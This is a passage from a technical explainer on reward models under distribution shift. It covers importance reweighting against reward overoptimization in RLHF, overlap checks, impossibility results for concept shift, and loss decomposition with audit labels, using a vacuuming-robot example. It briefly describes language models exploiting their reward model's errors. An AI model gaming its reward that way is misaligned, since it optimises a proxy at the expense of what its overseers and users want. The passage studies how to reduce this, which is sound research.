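$$w = \frac{P(s)\,\pi_i(y^+\mid s)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid s)\,P(y^+\succ y^-\mid s)}{P(s)\,\pi_1(y^+\mid s)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid s)\,P(y^+\succ y^-\mid s)} = \frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid s)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid s)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid s)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid s)}$$

The prompt probability P(s) cancels because the prompts come from the same source. The preference probability cancels because a person comparing two texts should reach the same judgment whichever model wrote them. A developer can compute the remaining terms because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The developer needs no classifier for this, but must have access to the model that wrote the labeled responses.

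In principle, the reward model should be refitted after every update to the language model. That would take too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. They refit the reward model to the original labels, weighting each pair for the current language model. In the first stage every weight is 1.
2. They reset the optimizer and the value function, a separate network that estimates how much reward to expect.
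3. They train the language model on 100,000 samples with the refitted reward model. The KL penalty now measures the distance from the language model at the start of the stage, not from the original one.
4. They repeat these steps for two or three stages in total, without collecting any new labels.

They first tried the method on a small problem where each action was a point in a plane. They used the full weights and a reward model with four hidden units, too few to represent the wavy true reward. With ordinary training, the agent improved at first and then stalled, but with reweighting it came close to the best possible policy in three stages. The result demonstrates the theory cleanly because the model was misspecified and the initial actions were spread widely enough to cover the later ones.

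In the language model experiments, a larger reward model replaced human labelers. It labeled 278,496 pairs of responses and later judged the results, so preferences could not change between labeling and testing. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. The standard method was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest model, which used a related algorithm called GRPO both with and without the correction.

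| Task and language model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard method | Corrected reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

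The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected version. The other rows are single runs. In a further test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward model training lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

### How much the weights contributed

The staged method changes several things at once, so Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on summaries with Pythia 1B. Ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and resetting the value function and optimizer gave 60.0%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the first reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 71.7%. Moving the reference point alone therefore produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between runs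 in the main experiment, and each figure here comes from one run.

Moving the reference point lets the language model drift farther from where it started. The researchers tested whether a weaker KL penalty in ordinary PPO would work as well. It helped, but less than the full method.

The remaining gain came with refitting the reward model, but the weights may have contributed little to it. All of the main language experiments used an exponent of 0.001 on the weights, so a pair that is a million times less likely under the current language model than under the original one gets a weight of 0.986. A second adjustment caps the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies, so no weight can exceed 1.0023. With an exponent of 0.001, the single score in the vacuuming example would move from 0.3600 to 0.3604, while the correct value is 0.84.

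Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probability ratios of individual tokens, the word pieces that a language model produces. Their chat responses had 106 tokens each, so a pair had 212, and a geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.005, five times the one they used.

They also varied the exponent in two-stage runs on summaries. Without the cap, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO. The win rates show no trend as the exponent increases thirtyfold, though they probably would if the weights were responsible for the improvement.

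The results are good evidence for the staged procedure as a whole but weak evidence for reweighting, because they don't include a run of the same procedure with a reward model refitted on equal weights, which would settle whether reweighting helps. A refit might help on its own, because the new reward model will have somewhat different accidental errors from the one that the language model learned to exploit.

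The exponent had to be small because overlap was poor in practice. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the original model could in theory have produced anything the later one writes, because its softmax output layer gives every possible response a probability above zero. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion under the original model is unlikely to appear among 278,496 pairs.

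Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, accurate weighted estimates need a sample of about exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the labeled distribution from the new one. For pairs of independent responses, D is twice the divergence for a single response. A sample of 278,496 is about exp(12.5), enough for a divergence of roughly 6 per response. A divergence of 20 per response would require more than 10¹⁷ labeled pairs. Ackermann and colleagues plot some of their training runs on a divergence axis that extends to 80.

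Their own error bound has the same weakness, because it is proportional to the largest possible weight. For whole responses, that weight is very large unless the designer flattens the weights, which controls the variance but gives up most of the correction.

Other methods add information about the current responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model the language model's internal states as they change during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort current responses into good and bad examples, discards ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model further on the rest. This keeps the training inputs up to date without new human labels, but it could reinforce the reward model's confident mistakes.

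Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, and they too use importance sampling to reduce it.

### Inferring the reward from successful behavior

Nine years before this work on language models, Finn and colleagues proposed a way to use unlabeled experience without weighting the old labels. They assume that the goal is the same in every setting, so an agent's successful behavior where rewards are available is evidence of what counts as success elsewhere. Their method, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from that behavior.

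The agent first learns a policy in the labeled settings using the true reward, with a bonus for varied behavior, and records a set of runs. S3G treats these runs as demonstrations. It assumes that the probability of a run τ grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(R(\tau)\big)$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The agent then repeats three steps. It tries its current policy in the unlabeled settings, adjusts the learned reward to make the demonstrations more probable under this formula, and improves the policy on the adjusted reward. Z depends on every possible run, so S3G estimates it from the runs collected so far, dividing each run's contribution by the probability of sampling it. This is importance sampling again, used here to estimate Z rather than to correct the mix of labels.

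Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four simulated tasks, again measuring success over both labeled and unlabeled settings.

| Task | Labeled settings | Unlabeled settings | Labeled settings only | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot steers around an obstacle | Height 0.2 | Height 0.5 | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-jointed arm reaches a target | Mass up to 70 | Mass up to 7,000 | 75% | 98% | 80% |
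| Same arm, target shown in an image | Narrower range of targets | Wider range of targets | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah-like robot jumps a wall | 0.2 meters | 0.5 meters | 56% | 79% | 86% |

S3G also did better on all four tasks than fitting a reward model to the labels by regression. On the first two, it beat training on the true reward. Finn and colleagues attribute this to shaping, meaning that the learned reward guided the agent towards the goal more effectively. The success rates therefore reflect how easy a reward was to learn from as well as whether it was right.

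In the first task, the obstacle became more than twice as tall, but the goal stayed in the same place. The obstacle's height was hidden from the robot, and it affected how to reach the goal but not what the designer wanted. The same is true of the arm's mass and the cheetah's wall. These experiments test whether a reward carries over to harder versions of a task with a fixed purpose.

### Checking overlap

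A designer reusing old labels has to check whether they cover the new condition. The effective sample size helps, but it can fail to reflect inputs that have no labels. Suppose half the floors after the party are covered in broken glass, which never happened during the labeled weekdays. Lightly dirty floors now make up 10% of the total and heavily dirty ones 40%, so their weights are 0.125 and 2. Both weights have halved, which leaves the effective sample size at 308.

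The designer can detect this problem from the average weight. If the labels cover every input, the weights average 1 over the labeled condition. Here they average 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, because half of the new condition has no counterpart among the labels. This check works only before the weights are rescaled, and many programs automatically rescale them to average 1. For a language model, the developer can average the unflattened weights over the labeled pairs. A result far below 1 means that the current model mostly writes responses the labels don't represent.

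The sample size also matters, because a rare input may have a large weight and still be missing from the labeled data. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives minimum sample sizes from the distance between the two distributions. It shows that with fewer samples, the weighted average is likely to be badly wrong for certain functions.

For complex inputs, the classifier that estimates the weights can also be used to check how much the old and new conditions overlap. If it does little better than guessing on held-out examples, the conditions overlap well as far as it can detect. If it is nearly always right, they barely overlap, but the difference may be irrelevant to the reward, such as a new date format in the prompts. The designer should look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new condition, and label some of them if the owner might care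 about what sets them apart.

When the labels are comparisons, it also matters which responses people compared with each other. Suppose labelers never compared a short answer with a long one. Adding 5 to the score of every long answer would not change any prediction about the labeled pairs. But it could reverse the choice between a short and a long answer in the new condition, even though both kinds appear often in the labels.

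Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this kind of coverage with a quantity they call connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{new}}(f-g)}$$

Here f and g are any two reward functions the model could represent, and Δ is the difference between the scores of two responses. The numerator measures how much f and g disagree about the labeled comparisons, and the denominator measures their disagreement about responses to the same prompt in the new condition. A low λ means the labels barely distinguish between some pair of reward functions that would rank new responses differently. In the example with short and long answers, λ is 0 if the model can represent both versions. The formula contains no labels, so a designer can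 compute λ before collecting any in the new condition.

Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound that is inversely proportional to λ. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the margins, which are the true differences in reward between responses, because a small error can reverse the order of two responses with nearly equal rewards. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

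They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real preference datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. Each reward model was a linear layer on top of a fixed language model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
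| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus more on safety and had much lower connectivity to the test data. Connectivity therefore helps explain differences in accuracy that margins alone do not. It predicts accuracy only roughly, because PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF. A separate reward model also relabeled the test set, so some of the differences may come from preferences that vary between datasets rather than from coverage.

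Overlap can shrink again each time the language model changes, so checking it once before training is not enough. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track the distribution of scores during training and to look for responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. They should also test the trained language model with something other than the reward model it was trained on. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this: the measure that matters for a reward model is the true reward earned by the policy trained with it, not the reward model's prediction error on the original responses.

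## Why reweighting cannot repair changed values

At night the robot meets the same mix of floors as after the party, so the importance weights are again 0.25 and 4. They still average 1 and the effective sample size is still 308, so the overlap checks pass. But the owner now values vacuuming either kind of floor 1.2 less, and neither the weights nor the checks depend on the owner's values. This drop changes p(r | x), a factor that the derivation of the weights canceled by assuming it stays the same.

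### Weights cancel out of a flexible fit

Suppose the designer minimizes squared error with a reward model f that is flexible enough to give every input its own score. Let m_old(x) be the average label for input x in the labeled condition. The expected weighted loss for that input is

$$w(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(f(x)-r)^2 \mid x\big] = w(x)\Big[\big(f(x)-m_{\text{old}}(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_{\text{old}}(r\mid x)\Big]$$

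The variance does not depend on f, and w(x) multiplies the whole bracket, so for any positive weight the loss is lowest at f(x) = m_old(x). This is why weighting left the separate scores for each kind of floor unchanged after the party. With enough labels, the weighted fit approaches m_old(x) wherever the weight is positive.

The correct score in the new condition is m_new(x), so the fitted model is left with an average squared error of

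$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[(m_{\text{old}}(x)-m_{\text{new}}(x))^2\big]$$

This expression does not contain w. It is 0 after the party. At night the two averages differ by 1.2 for both kinds of floor, so the squared error is 1.44 regardless of the weights or the number of weekday labels.

The same is true of comparisons. If labelers preferred response A to response B 80% of the time, a flexible Bradley–Terry model fits that pair best when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, regardless of the pair's weight. If people in the new condition prefer A only 30% of the time, the correct difference is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85.

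### No weighting reaches the night average

Weights do affect a cruder model that gives vacuuming one score for every floor. At night the correct score is

$$0.2\times(-1.0) + 0.8\times(-0.2) = -0.36$$

The weekday labels are 0.2 and 1.0. An average with nonnegative weights lies between the smallest and largest labels, so no such weighting can produce a score below 0.2.

| Weights on the weekday labels | Fitted score | Error after the party (correct score 0.84) | Error at night (correct score −0.36) |
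|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Importance weights | 0.84 | 0 | 1.20 |
| All on lightly dirty floors | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The importance weights remove the error after the party but increase it at night, because they emphasize heavily dirty floors, which have the highest daytime labels. The robot vacuums at night in all three rows.

Negative weights could produce the right number, −0.36, if lightly dirty floors had a total weight of 1.7 and heavily dirty ones −0.7. But the designer would already need to know that number to choose the weights, and a negative weight lowers the loss when the model mispredicts the labels it applies to.

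Reweighting can still match the new average if the values change less. Suppose the sleeper is hard to wake, and the noise lowers the value of vacuuming by only 0.3. Lightly dirty floors are then worth −0.1 and heavily dirty ones 0.7, for an average of 0.54. A model that gives all floors a single score would learn exactly 0.54 if lightly dirty floors got 57.5% of the weight, but that score is 0.64 too high for lightly dirty floors and 0.16 too low for heavily dirty ones. A model with separate scores would keep the daytime value of 0.2 for lightly dirty floors and vacuum them against the owner's wishes. A designer who checked only the average would miss both problems.

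### The factor that only new labels reveal

When values change, the full importance weight has a second factor:

$$w(x,r) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}(r\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(r\mid x)}$$

Suppose labelers preferred a detailed answer to a brief one in 80 of 100 comparisons, while users of a new product would prefer it only 30% of the time. The second factor is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the 80 labels that favor the detailed answer and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the other 20. The weighted counts are then 30 and 70, which match the new users' preferences.

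However, both factors depend on the 30%, and a designer needs labels from the new condition to learn that number, as Kouw and Loog noted for concept shift in general. A designer with enough new labels to know the 30% already has the answer for this pair, so the 100 old labels add nothing. Old labels could still help if the change follows a pattern across inputs, because the designer could then use new labels on some inputs to work out the factor for others.

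If the labels have no noise, the second factor may be undefined. Every lightly dirty floor received a label of 0.2 during the day and would receive −1.0 at night. The factor is 0/1 = 0 for the existing labels and 1/0 for a label of −1.0. The labels cover every kind of floor, but none has the value it would have at night.

Noise makes the ratio finite but not necessarily useful. If the day and night ratings for a floor are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, their KL divergence is 1.2²/(2 × 0.3²) = 8. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, an accurate weighted average would then require about exp(8), or 3,000, daytime ratings for each kind of floor. The few unusually low ratings would carry most of the weight, and the designer would still have to know the night distribution to calculate the weights.

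### Two worlds with the same data

No other method can avoid the problem using the same data. A designer might have the weekday labels and an unlimited supply of unlabeled floors from the new condition, 20% of them lightly dirty and 80% heavily dirty. These floors could come from the morning after a party, when vacuuming them is worth 0.84 on average, or from the night, when it is worth −0.36.

Any method that turns this data into an estimate v must give the same v in both worlds, because it receives the same data. The two true values are 1.20 apart, so

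$$|v-0.84| + |v-(-0.36)| \ge 1.20$$

and the error is at least 0.60 in one of the worlds. The midpoint, 0.24, has an error of exactly 0.60 in both. Importance weighting has no error in the first world and an error of 1.20 in the second. If a method involves chance, the bound applies to its average errors. Neither the amount of data nor the size of the model enters the calculation.

The bound is half the distance between the two values, so it shrinks if the designer can rule out large changes. If the noise could lower the value by at most 0.2, the average would lie between 0.64 and 0.84, and the midpoint would be off by at most 0.10. The designer could also tell the two worlds apart with one accurate label from the new condition, since the owner would rate a heavily dirty floor at 1.0 in one and −0.2 in the other.

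*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for image recognition systems whose categories change over time. In one of its examples, a factory revises its tolerances, so the same photograph of a component may now show a defect. The proposition compares two conditions that have the same distribution of inputs but different labels for some of them. Any sample of unlabeled inputs is equally probable in both, so no statistical test on such a sample can tell which labeling rule applies. If both rules are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong half the time.

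The proposition requires identical input distributions. A robot with a clock or a microphone would detect a difference between night and the morning after a party, so the proposition would not apply to those two conditions. But the robot could not work out from that difference alone how its owner's values had changed.

### Measuring the error is no easier

Estimating how often a reward model is wrong in the new condition is, in general, as hard as repairing it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their result concerns classifiers, which include reward models used to predict which of two responses a person prefers. They assume that the designer knows p_old(x, r) and p_new(x) exactly. They prove that the designer can then determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new condition if and only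 if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possibility for p_new(r | x).

The proof also constructs two worlds, whose versions of p_new(r | x) both fit everything the designer knows but differ on some inputs. Consider a classifier that answers 0 where label 1 is more probable in the first world than in the second, and 1 where label 1 is less probable. It makes more errors in the first world, but the designer's data are the same in both. The result does not rule out determining the accuracy of one particular classifier.

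Covariate shift with overlap leaves only one possibility, because p(r | x) stays the same. Label shift generally does too, because the unlabeled inputs generally determine how p(r | x) changes. A change in p(r | x) can therefore sometimes be repaired without new labels. For the robot, though, assuming label shift gives the wrong answer at night. The designer would see more heavily dirty floors, infer that labels of 1.0 had become more common, and arrive at 0.84 again.

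Garg and colleagues show that the assumptions of covariate shift and label shift can conflict. In their example, inputs with labels 0 and 1 follow two different normal distributions. Suppose the means are −1 and 1, and both labels are equally common in the labeled condition. In the new condition, 20% of the unlabeled inputs come from the first distribution and 80% from the second. A classifier that always answers 1 then has an error rate of about 33% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift. They state that the two rates differ for every classifier, but this is not true of one that answers 1 only for inputs above 0, which has an error rate of 16% under both assumptions. Still, a single classifier with different rates is enough to show that no method of estimating accuracy works for all kinds of shift.

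The same paper proposes a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled inputs below it equals the model's known error rate. It then predicts that the error rate on new inputs equals the share of them below that threshold. In tests on image and text datasets, its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The tests covered shifts such as corrupted images, newly collected versions of a dataset and unfamiliar subgroups, which mostly do not change an input's correct label. For the robot, the method would predict the same error rate at night as after the party.

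*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a practical example using models that predict which users will leave a service. Importance weighting estimated a model's performance accurately when only the population of users had changed. Its error was much larger when a failure in combining data distorted the recorded activity of some users. In the old data, users recorded as inactive were likely to leave, so weighting by recorded activity gave likely leavers too much weight. Optimal transport, which maps one distribution of inputs onto another, handled this failure well but did poorly when users' behavior changed. Each method assumes a particular cause of the shift, and the observed inputs alone are not enough to identify the actual cause.

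Labels from several old conditions do not solve the problem by themselves. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that if the relation between features and labels changes in an unlabeled condition, the data no longer determine their joint distribution there. It sorts the learned features into three groups by their causal relation to the label, which narrows down the possible changes. The same limit applies to prediction sets, which list several plausible labels instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that making these sets both reliable and small requires either new labels or an assumption that determines p_new(r | x).

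### The term that weights leave alone

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, separate the effect of changed inputs from that of changed labels. They consider labels of 0 or 1 and write f_old(x) and f_new(x) for the probability of label 1 in each condition. For any predictor h in the class under consideration, the error rate ε satisfies

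$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + d(p_{\text{old}}, p_{\text{new}}) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}|f_{\text{old}}-f_{\text{new}}|,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}|f_{\text{old}}-f_{\text{new}}|\big\}$$

Here d is the distance between the two input distributions, measured by comparing predictors from that class. Reweighting can reduce d by making the labeled condition resemble the new one. The last term measures how differently people label the same inputs. It is 0 under covariate shift, but reweighting cannot remove it when the labels differ for every input.

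For the robot, let 1 mean that the owner wants a floor vacuumed. The owner wants both kinds vacuumed during the day and after the party, but neither kind at night, so the last term is 0 after the party and 1 at night. Once the weights have matched the mix of floors, the first two terms are 0 for a robot that vacuums everything. The bound then guarantees no errors after the party but allows a 100% error rate at night. An upper bound does not usually show that the error will be large, but here the robot's error rate at night is in fact 100%.

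Many similar bounds exist. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) finds that they generally combine the error in the labeled condition, a distance between the input distributions, and a "nonestimable" term. The designer can use unlabeled inputs to calculate the distance, but usually needs at least some labels from the new condition to measure the last term.

Some methods try to avoid weights by learning features that have the same distribution in both conditions. Zhao and colleagues show how this can create a concept shift where none existed. In their example, old inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5, while new inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A predictor that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right. Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one gives both sets the same even spread between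 0 and 1, but label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the old condition and the lower half in the new one. The error rates of any predictor that uses only the shifted inputs add up to 100% across the two conditions, so a predictor that is perfect in the old condition is always wrong in the new one.

A robot designer makes the same mistake by deleting the input "someone is asleep" because it distinguishes night from day. The deletion makes night and day look more alike, but it also removes the fact that explains why the owner wants different things at those times.

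Zhao's group also proved that if the proportions of the labels differ between two conditions, forcing the features to match puts a lower limit on the sum of the error rates in those conditions. They tested this by training digit classifiers on one dataset and adapting them to another with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new dataset rose in the first few iterations and then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the old one kept improving.

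### Unchanged values are not enough either

The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) are in one respect more discouraging, because they hold even under covariate shift, when values stay the same. They concern learners that have labeled old inputs and unlabeled new ones. One theorem assumes that some predictor in a given class does well in both conditions, but allows the input distributions to differ widely. The other assumes that the input distributions are similar as measured by predictors in that class, but does not assume that any single predictor does well in both conditions.

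Redko and colleagues explain that in either case, every learning method fails for some labeling rule. However much data of these two types the method receives, its error rate in the new condition is at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%. The labels are 0 or 1, and the theorems do not require similar inputs to have similar labels.

Redko's group illustrates the second theorem with inputs that alternate along a line. Suppose the old inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all with label 0, and the new ones are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, all with label 1. No input occurs in both conditions, so no input's label has changed. A predictor that divides the line at one threshold can barely distinguish the two sets, so the threshold that fits the old labels perfectly is wrong on nearly all the new inputs. The overlap assumption rules this example out, so it illustrates the problem of missing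 labels more than that of changed values.

A second pair of examples shows that reweighting can make predictions worse when values change. Old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The predictor must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. With equal weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only for the 10% of inputs above 0.9. All the new inputs lie above 0.9. Importance weights discard the labels below 0.9, so the threshold moves to 1 and the predictor always answers 1.

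| Correct label for the new inputs | Error rate with equal weights | Error rate with importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as among the old labels | 100% | 0% |
| 0, because values changed | 0% | 100% |

(The survey also prints 1 as the correct label in the second case, but its error rates require 0.) The old labels and unlabeled new inputs are the same in both rows, so the designer cannot use them to decide whether to reweight.

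Even when values are unchanged and the old and new conditions overlap well, learning without new labels can require a very large sample. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a case with only two candidate predictors, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0. One of them is perfect in the new condition, and a single new label would identify it. No importance weight exceeds 2. Without new labels, the required number of old labels and unlabeled new inputs grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With 10¹² possible inputs, a guarantee of at most 10% error with 90% confidence requires at least 770,000 examples. Old labels are informative only if their inputs also occur in the new condition, and with so many possible inputs, the same one rarely appears in both samples.

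Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels makes learning easier, but the minimum number of examples can still grow exponentially with the number of features. Ben-David and Urner also identify settings in which most of the examples can be unlabeled, which makes a large sample easier to collect.

### What a pretrained model adds

All of these results apply to a designer who has only old labels, unlabeled inputs and explicit assumptions. A reward model built on a large language model can also draw on that model's training text, which includes many accounts of what people want in different circumstances, including complaints about noise at night. If the input mentions that someone is asleep, the reward model may well give vacuuming a low score, even though no label covered that case. This is a serious objection to the two-worlds argument, because the model can distinguish the party from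 the night and has evidence about how people's values differ between them.

In the terms of Garg's group, pretrained knowledge acts as an assumption about p_new(r | x). This assumption is probably often correct for values that most people share, but the weekday labels cannot confirm it because they are consistent with any values at night. Two reward models that agree about every weekday floor but disagree about every floor at night would have the same accuracy on held-out weekday labels. For this reason, Le and colleagues tested their reward models on other datasets as well as on held-out labels.

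The model also needs the relevant facts in its input. If it receives only the state of the floor, what it has learned about sleeping people cannot affect the score. Even with the sleeper in the input, it has learned more about people in general than about this owner. Suppose two owners gave the same weekday labels. One wakes at the slightest sound, while the other takes out a hearing aid at night and wants clean floors by morning. The model receives the same input for both, so it gives them the same score. If night vacuuming is worth −0.36 to the first and 0.84 to the second, that score is off by at least 0.60 for one of them. Adding the hearing aid to the input lets the model distinguish these two owners, but others will differ in ways the input still omits.

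The designer can also describe the change in words. Lamaakal and colleagues combine a written description of the new rules with a few new labels, because a description can explain what changed without showing exactly which inputs it affects. For example, "Don't vacuum if it would wake someone" does not settle whether spilled milk at midnight justifies the noise. In their image experiments, the combined method was better than replacing the text prompt at learning the new rules while keeping what remained valid.

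A more powerful model cannot make up for labels that lack the necessary information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer a person's reward from example comparisons, without retraining. It proves that if the examples record only which option the person chose, such a model cannot adapt to reward functions it has not seen, even with an expressive architecture and unlimited data. Also recording how long the person took to choose makes adaptation possible.

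Researchers who use language models in place of human respondents have encountered a related problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer panels, reexamines an earlier formula meant to correct for concept shift. The formula added an estimated shift g(x) to each simulated answer and then subtracted a prediction for real people. Because that prediction was the sum of a prediction for simulated people and the same g(x), the estimated shift canceled out exactly. The correction had often appeared to work because the average answer of real people supplied most of the final estimate.

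## Finding out which shift is present

A designer who has unlabeled inputs from the new condition can test for covariate shift without collecting more labels. Testing for concept shift requires audit labels, a small set of labels collected in the new condition.

### What unlabeled inputs can show

The usual test for covariate shift measures how accurately the classifier used to estimate importance weights can tell old inputs from new ones, on a held-out set with equal numbers of each. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, no classifier can be expected to beat chance. Guessing gets 59 or more out of 100 right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence of covariate shift. A lower score is only weak evidence against it, because the classifier may be too simple, or trained on too little data, to detect the shift.

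The best classifier for the robot's floors labels a floor "new" whenever it is heavily dirty. It is right 80% of the time whether the new condition is the party or the night, so it detects the covariate shift in both cases but not the change in values at night.

Another detector needs only the reward model's own scores. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, computed an energy score for each prompt with two responses:

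$$-\log\left(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}\right)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The energy is high when both scores are low, which they took as a sign that the text was unlike the training data. They tested this on English text translated into French, German and Spanish. A randomly chosen translated example had higher energy than a randomly chosen English one 73% of the time when only the responses were translated, 63% when only the prompts were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. One weakness is that Bradley–Terry training fixes only the difference between r₁ and r₂, while the energy also depends on how high both scores are. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that the inputs are unfamiliar.

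### Splitting the loss with audit labels

Once people have judged a random sample of inputs from the new condition, the designer can compare the reward model's loss on this sample with its loss on old labels held out from training. The loss might be the share of comparisons on which the model and the person disagree. Unfamiliar inputs and changed values can both raise the loss, so the designer cannot tell the cause from the rise alone. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the rise into parts with a method called Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), described in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

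Let R_old(x) be the average loss on input x according to people's labels in the labeled condition, and R_new(x) the average loss according to their labels in the new one. Comparing the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both conditions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)+p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

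The rise in loss is then the sum of three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}]
={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_{s}[R_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}]\big)\\
&+\mathbb{E}_{s}[R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}]\\
&+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}}]-\mathbb{E}_{s}[R_{\text{new}}]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

| Term | What raises it | What to try if it is large |
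|---|---|---|
| Harder shared inputs | The new condition has more of the inputs that the model already misjudged | Refit with reweighted old labels |
| Changed labels | People judge the same inputs differently | Collect new labels, or add a missing context variable |
| Rare or unseen inputs | The model does badly on inputs with few or no old labels | Label more of those inputs |

Nobody can sample from the shared distribution directly, but the classifier that tells the conditions apart supplies the weights to imitate it. Let π(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from the new condition, after training on equal numbers from each. The designer then proceeds as follows:

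1. Average the loss over the held-out old labels, and separately over the audit labels. These are the losses in the labeled and new conditions.
2. Average the loss over the held-out old labels again, weighting each by π(x). This estimates the loss on shared inputs with old labels.
3. Average the loss over the audit labels again, weighting each by 1 − π(x). This estimates the loss on shared inputs with new labels.
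4. Subtract each of the four losses from the next to get the three terms.

If the two conditions have unequal numbers of inputs, the designer divides both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the share of inputs from the new condition. The classifier should not score inputs it was trained on, because it could have memorized which condition they came from.

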